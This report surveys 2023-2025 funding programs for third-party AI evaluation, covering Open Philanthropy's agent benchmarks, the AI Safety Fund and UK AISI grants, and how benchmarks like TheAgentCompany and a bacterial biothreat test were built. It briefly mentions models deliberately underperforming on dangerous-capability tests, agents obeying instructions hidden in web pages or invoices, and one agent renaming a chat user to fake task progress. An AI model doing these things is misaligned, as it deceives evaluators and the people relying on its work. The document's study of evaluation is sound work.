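# Funding programs for third-party AI evaluation research, 2023 to 2025

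## What third-party evaluation is and why funders began paying for it

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by someone other than the company that made it. The outsider may write the test, run it, or both. Between October 2023 and early 2025, four funders publicly offered money for such work. Two were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation mainly funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The others were the British government, through its AI Safety Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that set up an AI Safety Fund with money from AI companies and private donors.

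Two of these bodies have since changed their names. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it now wants to direct money from many donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It issued its 2023 and 2025 calls for evaluation work under the old name, and they are now on Coefficient Giving's website. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the new name to national security and crime but said the institute's work "won't change".

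### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Most of the well-known benchmarks of 2023 asked chatbots self-contained questions and counted the right answers. That format doesn't work well for AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model picks, in a web browser or on a command line, and returns the results so that the model can pick the next action. Open Philanthropy illustrated the difference in its November 2023 call for proposals with the example of identity theft, which a chatbot can give advice on but a capable agent could carry out from start to finish.

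In a test of an AI agent from the same year, Megan Kinniment and colleagues had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 try to "phish" a volunteer, or trick the person with a fake message. The agent looked up its target online, wrote a reasonable email and made an unconvincing web page. Kinniment's team could mark an attempt as complete, partially complete or incomplete. Open Philanthropy, which discussed the task in its call, thought that graders could measure performance more finely than three levels allowed, since agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks. Graders could score each part of the task (researching a person, writing the email, copying a university's login page), ask an expert to rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came, or count how often a human had to help.

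The phishing task is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. Finding out whether the same model would turn away a real criminal requires a separate test. An agent that succeeds at a capability test has the ability, but one that fails may only have been given poor tools or unclear instructions. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best elicitation, and it can change a test's result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found that OpenAI's o1-preview model did significantly better after changes to the software around it. Coefficient Giving cites this finding in its 2025 call as the kind of work it would like to see more of.

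### Why a company's own tests were not enough

Benchmark scores had few consequences beyond prestige until 2023, when companies began to tie their precautions to what their models could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that year, defines a series of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* describes these levels as determining the safety and security requirements for models with specific capabilities. Policies of this kind, called safety frameworks, center on if-then commitments: if a model reaches some threshold of ability, the company takes a specified step, such as tightening its security or pausing the training of stronger models until protections are ready. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

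The if-then form is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Some researchers in 2023 expected AI agents to outdo human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, and others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Both groups could accept a rule that imposes no burden until a test detects the dangerous ability. But such a rule depends heavily on the test, and the company that runs the test also bears the burden of a bad result.

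In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute, a public testing body. He argued that it was needed because the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The claim that only developers were testing AI was an exaggeration, since university groups were publishing benchmarks and METR had a suite of agent tasks. It was closer to the truth for unreleased models, because developers decided who could access them.

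The conflict of interest can distort results even if no one cheats. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) warns that firms rushing to capture a market will press their evaluation teams to approve products too early. It adds that an AI developer can often get a high score on a test by training the model on the test's own data, which would be very hard to do with a properly designed car crash test. It therefore proposes independent "evaluation authorities" that would keep the test data to themselves. On tests for dangerous abilities, a company instead gains from a low score, which it can get by putting little effort into eliciting those abilities. Deliberate manipulation is also possible, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 call lists as an open research question how easily someone could retrain a model to do badly on such a test without detection.

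Outside testers have advantages besides a lack of commercial motive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites scale, since thousands of people are willing to look for risks, and diversity, since developers' staff often differ greatly from the people whom AI harms most. But outsiders know less about the model and work on terms that its maker sets. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) collects evidence that developers choose who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Coefficient Giving concedes that outside evaluators have often had too little time and access, which made their results rushed and uncertain.

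Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026) separates "second-party" evaluation, by a tester under contract to the developer, from "third-party" evaluation, by someone with no such tie. Many writers use "third-party" for both, but the difference matters most when evaluators are paid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

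Grants from a body that does not make models spare evaluators the conflict of being paid by the developer, but they can still have other financial conflicts, as well as political and ideological ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to manage, because disclosure and recusal work mainly for financial ones. It also includes a recommendation that companies pay for evaluation without choosing the evaluator. The AI Safety Fund was an early, voluntary approximation of this arrangement. Companies supplied part of the money, and a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, at first administered it. Even when a grant pays outside researchers to build a benchmark, the developer may still run it and report the score.

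### Who paid before, and why hard tests stayed scarce

Before these programs, money for outside evaluation came mostly from three places, and none of them reliably produced difficult tests written by experts.

Philanthropists gave nonprofits general support, which keeps an organisation running and lets it decide what to build. Coefficient Giving says that it began making AI safety grants in 2015 and that its grantees went on to do leading work in alignment, control and governance, a list that does not include evaluation. METR started as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

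University researchers built many of the public benchmarks on academic budgets. A few graduate students can build a question set with an automatic answer key. The early benchmarks for agents were more ambitious, but Open Philanthropy complained in 2023 that some used text adventures or video games, whose connection to real work is debatable. Most of the others, it said, tested errands such as retrieving simple facts from the web. An agent could do such errands perfectly without anyone learning how close it was to doing a professional's job, let alone causing a disaster.

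Contracts with AI companies could pay for harder tests, but a company that commissions a test has no particular reason to publish it, so other researchers often do not see the tasks or results.

The expense of a hard test partly explains the gap. If a task would take a specialist several hours, somebody has to pay one specialist to write it and probably another to attempt it, to give a human score for comparison. Building the software environment in which the agent works and running the models also cost money. Open Philanthropy expected to spend between $300,000 and $3 million per benchmark. People who can do the work, such as a virologist who can also write an automated test harness, are also rare and hard to hire on a university salary. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that demand for good safety evaluations was "outpacing the supply", and that a strong one takes subject expertise together with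 coding and AI experience, a combination it had found very unusual.

No single company has much reason to pay for a test that everyone will use. Coefficient Giving argues that competition leads firms to underinvest in safety research in general, because the rewards of advancing AI go quickly to the leading firms, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others. Anthropic is a partial exception, since its own policy committed it to measuring abilities for which good tests barely existed.

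### The programs side by side

The AI Safety Fund came first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (October 2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists had committed over $10 million. The Forum presented the fund as part of keeping a promise its members had made at the White House to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. The fund gave award sizes in later requests for proposals, the public documents in which a funder states what it wants to pay for: its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents.

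Open Philanthropy followed in November 2023 and opened a second call on evaluations in early 2025. Its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* gives the grant range for the second call. Anthropic opened its initiative between the two calls. The UK's AI Security Institute ran several schemes at once. Its bounty, whose terms it set out in late 2024, paid people for individual tests. The grants went through separate programs, which the UK government announced in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* and *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute's *Grants* gives further terms.

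| Date | Program | Type of money | Total | Size per award | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund, Frontier Model Forum | Pooled (companies and philanthropists) | Over $10 million committed | $350,000–$600,000 in the 2024 AI Safety Fund call on cybersecurity; up to $500,000 in the AI Safety Fund call on agents | New model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate probing for harmful abilities or outputs) |
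| November 2023 | Benchmarks for AI agents, Open Philanthropy | Philanthropic | $25 million granted by July 2024 | $300,000–$3 million expected | Agents' performance on consequential real-world tasks |
| Mid-2024 | Third-party evaluations initiative, Anthropic | Company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tests for its AI Safety Levels, advanced capability and safety metrics, tools for building evaluations |
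| October 2024 | Systemic Safety Grants, UK government | Government | £8.5 million, of which £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Society's resilience to AI risks |
| Late 2024 | Evaluations bounty, AI Security Institute | Government | Undisclosed | £3,000–£15,000 per successful task, plus £2,000 for computing | Tests of autonomous abilities, and software that improves agents' performance |
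| Early 2025 | Capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy | Philanthropic | Undisclosed | $200,000–$5 million | Benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, access for outside testers |
| March 2025 | Challenge Fund, UK government | Government | £5 million | £50,000–£200,000 | AI security, including misuse and human oversight |

The totals are not directly comparable. Open Philanthropy's $25 million is what it had granted by the time it closed the call. The British figures are budgets, and the AI Safety Fund's is an opening commitment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million of that commitment, for 11 projects in December 2025. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's register of contracts, lists £2.3 million to administer a fund for external evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025. This may be the bounty,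 since the dates fit, but the entry does not name it. The Systemic Safety Grants are only loosely related to the rest, since the government described testing models as just one part of the institute's mission and aimed these grants at the places where people use AI, such as hospitals and energy networks.

### How funding can skew a field

So few people can build hard tests that a funder with a few million dollars can influence what a good share of them work on through the topics it chooses. When Sunak announced the UK institute in 2023, its remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Its Systemic Safety Grants later invited work on deepfakes and misinformation, but the 2025 announcement of the institute's new name included a statement that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call limited new benchmarks to abilities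 relevant to global catastrophic risk, its term for a risk of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. Anthropic's list was wider and included discrimination and emotional dependence on AI, though it put the tests for its safety levels first.

Coefficient Giving chooses causes partly by how neglected they are, so it concentrates its grants deliberately. This does not necessarily distort the field. If other funders already support research on bias, a funder that specializes in catastrophic risk may make the field more balanced. Judging whether its grants skewed research requires knowing what researchers would otherwise have worked on and what other funders were paying for.

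Funders can also skew a field by favoring one kind of work, whatever its topic. A new benchmark is easy to specify in a grant because it has a name, a number of tasks and a completion date. Methodology research, meaning work on how to run, score and interpret evaluations, is harder to specify in advance, and a better estimate of the error in an existing test attracts less notice than a new test. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call required each project to produce a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. A companion call, announced the same day in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023), invited other ways of studying the effects of language models, including controlled trials, opinion polls and expert forecasts. When the companion call closed in May 2024, Open Philanthropy had granted $2 million through it, compared with $25 million for benchmarks. Neither call was mainly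 for methodology, so the gap shows a preference for benchmarks over impact studies but not how methodology research would have fared.

Some kinds of evaluation research apply to more than one topic. A method for putting error bars on a score works as well for a test of racial bias as for a test of hacking. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call reflects this. It required benchmarks to concern catastrophic risks but allowed proposals on the science of evaluation to study any capability, provided the results might carry over to dangerous ones.

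## Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents

Open Philanthropy opened its call for agent benchmarks on 10 November 2023 and closed it on 26 July 2024, by which time it had granted $25 million. None of the other three funders announced as much for third-party evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw its grants for research that might clarify the risks from AI, drafted most of the call. Open Philanthropy accepted applications from academics, nonprofits and individuals, and from companies if the money was restricted to one project. Projects could run from six months to two years, and grants could cover salaries and the cost of running the models.

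### A dispute that existing scores could not settle

The call began with a disagreement among experts. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers had urged people to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose AI would outperform humans. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that a "system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Both sides had access to the same benchmark scores, but few people changed their minds because of them.

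Open Philanthropy had some evidence that higher benchmark scores would not settle disagreements about the danger. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and forecasters debated the chance of near-term catastrophes. The skeptics and the worried made the same forecasts for two well-known tests, MATH (a set of competition problems) and MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam). They still disagreed about the danger, because they drew opposite conclusions from the scores they expected.

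Open Philanthropy wanted tests from which researchers could extrapolate to much larger events. It was concerned with agents that could replace people in professions employing a large share of the workforce, steal or destroy billions of dollars or kill thousands of people if they aimed to, or hugely speed up research, especially AI research. It wanted a high score to make skeptics much more open to these possibilities and a low score to make worried experts less worried.

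A low score can mislead because of poor elicitation or because it is out of date. In 2023 models were improving so fast that a reassuring result could be outdated within months, and Open Philanthropy allowed for this by asking only that a low score reassure a worried expert "for the time being".

### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy gave priority to three properties in a benchmark, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

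Psychologists coined the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Open Philanthropy explained it with the interview question "How satisfied are you with your life?" An unhappy person may answer cheerfully out of embarrassment and so get a high score. A benchmark can similarly overstate or understate an agent's abilities.

The call mainly sought tasks from real professions and test environments close to the real ones, though applicants could simulate parts for safety or convenience. Games faced a higher bar because nobody knows how much real-world impact a given level of chess skill implies, and skeptics and enthusiasts would interpret the same result differently. In webinar slides about the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the team pointed to WebShop, a simulated online shop whose makers also tested whether agents' skills carried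 over to real sites.

It is somewhat unclear what the benchmarks had to measure. The slides describe construct validity as measuring the skill that a benchmark claims to measure, but in the call itself, the property to be measured is how much impact agents will have on the world in the near future. Impact also depends on prices, laws and whether employers trust the software, so even a perfect test of skill would not fully measure it. Taking tasks from real jobs only partly solves this problem.

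Open Philanthropy wanted the tasks to be consequential, meaning that it would be a big deal if an agent solved the hardest ones. Its most extreme example came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had proposed asking an AI system to make a million dollars. Under its more modest working standard, at least one task should take a typical expert in a fairly common and lucrative profession a few hours or more, which is close to the two to eight hours that Anthropic had set for the tasks in its own safety policy. Most of the other tasks could be shorter. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* gives the example of hacking tasks that range from SQL injection, a common attack that slips commands into a website's database, to finding previously unknown flaws.

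On a continuous scale, scores climb gradually as agents improve. A benchmark that stays near zero for two years and then leaps gives no advance warning. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to create a continuous scale, since scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%. Besides the partial credit it proposed for the phishing task, it suggested starting an agent partway through a job to see whether it could finish. It also suggested a series of increasingly difficult tasks, from changing one feature in a small program to reorganizing a large one, and tasks with no obvious ceiling. In most MLAgentBench tasks, for example, an agent tries to improve a smaller model or another piece of software, and a better agent can keep finding improvements.

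### What Open Philanthropy would give up

Benchmarks with these properties are expensive, and Open Philanthropy expected the properties to conflict with what benchmark builders usually want. It was willing to fund tasks that took hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each to run, and to accept human graders where no program could grade the work. The webinar team gave the example of call centers, where customers' preferences determine whether AI has surpassed the staff.

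Open Philanthropy also did not require exact reproducibility. An agent that has to deal with people may succeed at a task one day and fail it the next. Open Philanthropy would consider benchmarks with only ten or twenty hard tasks, whereas WebArena, a benchmark of web errands such as canceling an order, had 812. With twenty tasks, one lucky success raises the score by five percentage points.

This ordering makes sense for a test meant to change experts' minds, but less so for one that somebody has to run on every new model, often in a hurry. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the text of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, notes that the British and American government institutes used two of the funded benchmarks, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test models before release. Both have automatic scoring, one of the conveniences that Open Philanthropy had been willing to give up.

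### What it would not fund

Open Philanthropy listed several kinds of work that it would turn down:

- Question answering without an agent. This ruled out new tests like MMLU, in which a model only has to produce text. An applicant could still use a task that a chatbot might manage, provided that the project tested agents on it.
- Better designs for agents. A team might improve an agent in the course of getting a fair baseline score, but that could not be the main aim.
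- Refusals under attack. Some researchers test whether a model still turns down harmful requests when a user tries to trick it, or when someone hides instructions in a web page it reads. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how competently agents perform when they do not refuse.
- Alignment, values, ethics and fairness. Open Philanthropy gave no separate reason for this exclusion, which follows from its focus on what agents can do.
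- Beneficial applications, such as tools for doctors or translation into languages with few resources.

Open Philanthropy excluded refusals from the call, though it described one objection to this as plausible. Some researchers argued that agents were commercially limited because they were so easy to trick, which would make resistance to tricks part of real-world ability. For example, an employer would not trust an agent with the company accounts if it obeyed instructions hidden in an invoice. The call applied the same rule to dangerous abilities, where leaving refusals out makes more sense because a careful tester should assume that a determined criminal will get past the safeguards.

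Open Philanthropy also excluded trials, surveys and forecasts of AI's effects, but only because they belonged in the companion call, a *Request for Proposals* on real-world impacts. That call invited, among other things, forecasts of what would happen in the world if models reached a given benchmark score. Such forecasts could have provided the advance interpretation of scores that the benchmarks lacked. Open Philanthropy expected proposals to the companion call to vary more in value and warned that it would reject more of them. It granted $2 million through that call, part of which paid for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

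### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Both organizations publish short grant records. The 19 awards below account for $19.7 million of the $25 million.

| Recipient | What the project tests | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | Cybersecurity | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
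| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | Cyberoffense | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | Hacking, further support | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
| FutureHouse | Biology research and development | $2,946,250 | Good Ventures |
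| Center for Open Science | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | Replicating computational science papers | $622,167 | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine learning projects | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
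| Boston University | Academic machine learning research | $756,396 | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Web-based office work | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
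| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | Good Ventures |
| Harmony Intelligence | Making money autonomously | $54,270 | Good Ventures |

Cybersecurity projects received $8.2 million, a little over two-fifths of the total in the table. Projects on biology and on checking scientific work received $5.3 million, and projects on AI research about $3.9 million. Benchmarks of ordinary professional work, meaning software engineering, office tasks and data science, received only $2.1 million. That is a small share, given that the call opened with a dispute over whether agents would replace professionals. But hacking and automated research matched the other two developments that Open Philanthropy wanted to foresee, and the applications it received will have limited its choices.

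Harmony Intelligence received $54,270, the smallest grant in the table, for a public benchmark of whether agents can make money by themselves. The benchmark corresponds to Suleyman's million-dollar test, the most consequential task mentioned in the call. Good Ventures updated the grant amount in June 2025, so the original award may have been different.

Some of the projects were designed to test whether agents can check scientists' research, which scientists find hard to do for one another. Jian Wu (2024), a member of the Old Dominion University team, describes the Center for Open Science project in *Benchmark*. Pennsylvania State and Notre Dame also took part. The project aimed to find out whether language models can evaluate and replicate published research and carry out their own studies. The Oxford team, led by Jakob Foerster, chose the narrower task of reproducing results from papers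 in computational science and engineering, where an agent can do most of the work on a computer.

Not all the recipients shared the funder's worries. One recipient, Narayanan, is among the best-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. If the purpose was to produce evidence that both worried funders and skeptics would accept, it made sense to pay a skeptic to build some of the tests.

Some awards fall outside the call's opening and closing dates. Kang received a second grant in April 2025, nine months after the call closed, and the Good Ventures record for the Algorithmic Research Group refers to earlier support from September 2023, before the call opened. That earlier support is probably the Kenney grant, since the two projects have nearly identical descriptions.

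### A simulated company

The Carnegie Mellon grant paid for research led by Graham Neubig on a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. In December 2024 Frank Xu, Neubig and colleagues published *TheAgentCompany*, whose subtitle is nearly identical to the name of the call. *TheAgentCompany* simulates a software firm with its own websites for code, shared documents, project planning and chat. An agent acts as an employee and attempts 175 tasks in software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. Some tasks require it to get information from colleagues, who are also language models.

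Each task has checkpoints worth points. An agent scores 1 for completing the whole task and otherwise gets half the fraction of points it earned, so three points out of four give 0.375. Of the models first tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24% of the tasks and scoring 34% with partial credit. It took about 29 steps and $6 per task on average. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came second, completing 11%. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 30% completed and 39% with partial credit.

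Of the three Cs, the benchmark does best on construct validity. The tasks resemble office work and use software that real firms use, and Xu's team used American employment data to help choose the jobs. The failures were also informative. In one attempt, the agent could not find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match. However, the team wrote most of the content from its own experience of such workplaces and had no professionals attempt the tasks for comparison. The 24% score therefore measures how often the agent finished a task, but not how it compares with the accountants or managers who do these jobs.

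The tasks do less well at being consequential. Xu's team said the tasks were on the straightforward side because programs had to be able to grade them, and that they left out creative work such as designing a system or thinking up a product. Open Philanthropy had predicted this conflict between difficulty and ease of grading. It had offered to pay for a handful of very hard tasks with human graders, but the team built a larger set that is easier to grade.

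Partial credit helps with the third C, continuity, but leaves a jump at the end. An agent that improves from two points out of four to three gains 0.125, while one that improves from three to four gains 0.625. There is a good argument for weighting completion so heavily, since a payroll that is three-quarters done is not worth three-quarters as much as a finished one.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a later benchmark, is closer to the labor market because it uses whole projects from online freelance platforms, in fields including game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Human professionals had already completed all of the projects, so agents' work can be compared with theirs, which *TheAgentCompany* doesn't allow. The best agent in October 2025 matched the professional's work on 2.5% of the projects.

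### The objection that benchmarks speed up AI

Good tests can help AI developers as well as people who worry about AI. An impressive score may reveal a commercial use and attract investment, and reliable measurements let researchers try out changes to a model and keep the ones that work. For these reasons, Cotra expected the call to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought that faster progress was harmful, other things being equal, but argued that the benefits of the call were larger. If powerful AI was close, better measurements would convince people of it and let them tie precautions to what models could do.

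Cotra also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it is a mistake. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) reports that, to check for this, she wrote in September 2023 to 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

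The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the views of her own community, but weaker evidence that the benefits exceed the harm, because she chose the recipients and 17 of them did not answer. She acknowledged that the result depended on whom she asked, and tried to include people from universities, AI companies and policy work. The main question also excluded opportunity cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was firmly positive, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

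Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had no idea whether the effect would be good or bad, raised a different problem. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would provide "a false sense of security", and he saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found dangerous abilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on AI development. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought the effect depended on what the money funded. Small training runs under about $1 million seemed fine to him, but a $5 million run to train a frontier model on game environments seemed bad. Open Philanthropy's rule against projects to build better agents partly addresses Habryka's concern but not Soares's.

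In 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made the argument more specific by pointing out that two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. The two grants totaled about $1.6 million. Narasimhan at Princeton had described his goal as building intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project, OpenDevin, was an open-source agent for writing software.

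Max Nadeau, who worked on the call with Cotra, had addressed this point in the webinar the previous November, when he said that a team needs a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. According to the webinar slides, builders could keep some benchmarks private. The slides also give the presenter's personal view that, for most benchmarks, the gains in consensus and governance outweigh the acceleration. On the forum, one defender of the grants argued that it can be right to fund the useful part of a person's work even if other parts are harmful. He thought benchmarks suit this approach better than most research because a funder can see whether it got what it paid for, but he also suspected that many such projects would be underwhelming.

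The baseline agent in *TheAgentCompany* was OpenHands, the new name for OpenDevin, so the benchmark measured an agent built by the professor's company and showed its developers where it failed. Narasimhan's group had released SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, shortly before the call, and AI companies competed on it for the next two years. This competition supports the claim that benchmarks become targets, but it also suggests that the companies did not need Open Philanthropy to give them one. The $1.6 million was also far less than they were spending on agents.

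### The conflict of interest over METR

METR was called ARC Evals while it was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, founded. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in a footnote to the call. Cotra wrote in a note to her survey that ARC Evals could not apply for the funding because of the marriage.

Barring ARC Evals kept the conflict of interest out of the grants, but not out of the content of the call. Open Philanthropy presented METR's hardest tasks as a model of consequential tasks, and recommended METR's software and task format to applicants. Christiano and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, both commented on a draft, and Christiano answered the acceleration survey. METR had one of very few sets of hard agent tasks in 2023, so an author with no ties to it would probably have cited it too.

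Open Philanthropy also thanked Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto for feedback on the draft, and they went on to lead the two Stanford projects, which together received $3.8 million. Funders in a small field often consult experts who later apply for grants. Nothing suggests that Liang and Hashimoto won theirs because they had given feedback, but they knew earlier than other applicants what Open Philanthropy was looking for.

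## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Four of the AI Safety Fund's eight donors made the models that grantees would test, so its conflicts of interest came from its funding, whereas those in Open Philanthropy's call came from personal ties. The four were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives the fund's size as $12 million, somewhat more than the opening commitment.

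The Frontier Model Forum announced the fund in October 2023 and promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the first open call came in November 2024. In the meantime, the fund gave money to applicants it had approached.

### Rules to keep the donors at a distance

The Meridian Institute, the fund's first administrator, took advice from a committee of outside experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. The Forum's announcement did not specify how many seats each group would have, or whether the company experts would see individual proposals.

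When the AI Safety Fund opened to all applicants, it added some written protections. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, and the fund told them that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing those funders would not rule out an award. The protections did not cover the fund's choice of research topics, which it made before anyone applied, or address whether industry control affected that choice.

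According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024), Meridian also limited the money to research on deployed versions of general-purpose models. Grantees could not use it to test a model before release, when a bad result might still delay the launch. Nor could they use it to test versions that companies don't release, such as a model without the training and filters that make the public version refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want those versions because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered.

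The rule let grantees start work without asking a model's maker for permission, because anyone can buy access to a deployed model. But only the four companies could have let outsiders test their models before deployment, and under this rule they contributed only money.

The fund worded the restriction more loosely in its later calls. In the calls on cybersecurity and AI agents, it asked for projects on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". In the biosecurity call, it also allowed projects on applications of the models and on specialized AI tools for biological design.

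### The 2024 grants

The fund gave its first $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000 each. The grants supported biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways of identifying deceptive behavior by AI. Meridian had invited all of the applications. Invitations are faster than an open competition and may produce similar results in a field with so few qualified teams, but researchers unknown to the fund had no chance to apply.

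Meridian said it would publish the grantees' names on the fund's website in July 2024 and make the results public. The Forum's annual report and its June 2025 post, *Latest from the FMF*, describe two of the 12 projects. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built to measure how well models can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The other is a benchmark of bacterial threats by Nemesys Insights, a private firm. Both projects are about biology, so the descriptions don't cover what the grants on deceptive behavior produced.

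### The bacterial biothreat benchmark

The firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group worked together to measure how much a language model would help someone planning a bacterial attack. They thought existing tests gave a distorted answer. One of the best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that a long list of unconnected questions can understate the danger. A model that answers only a quarter of them correctly could be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests if those questions cover one task fairly completely.

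The team also thought that existing tests focused on sophisticated threats. Amateurs are more likely than states to attempt an attack, and they gain more from help because they know less to begin with. Their questions may look just like a harmless beginner's, which would make misuse harder to spot. Biology tests also leave out much of what an attacker has to do, such as keeping the plan secret, because it isn't biology.

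With help from ten biosecurity experts, Ackerman's team first divided an attacker's work into nine categories and 27 narrower elements, and identified 117 tasks within them. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The non-experts imitated attackers without scientific skills. The team cut the 2,991 questions to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general. Because each question belongs to a task, an evaluator can see at which stage a model helps most, which a single score would not show.

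Evaluators still have to turn a question into a prompt, the exact text they give to the model. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, collected over 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing them online, from red-team exercises and from existing benchmarks, and kept 1,010. They selected mainly for uplift, meaning help beyond what other sources of information provide. They dropped prompts that an ordinary web search could easily answer, because a model's correct answer to those would not make anyone more dangerous.

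*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the benchmark on one frontier model. Experts rated each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and how harmful it would be to publish. The team set two thresholds, 6 for a cautious evaluator and 8 for a more tolerant one.

The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts, but the team expects a safe model to refuse most of them. Its answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for harm, so they were mostly correct but often lacked the detail someone would need to act on them. About 10% of the answers passed the cautious threshold on all three ratings, and 1% passed the tolerant one. The team judged the current risk relatively low and gave the model an overall B+ by the cautious standard and an A- by the tolerant one.

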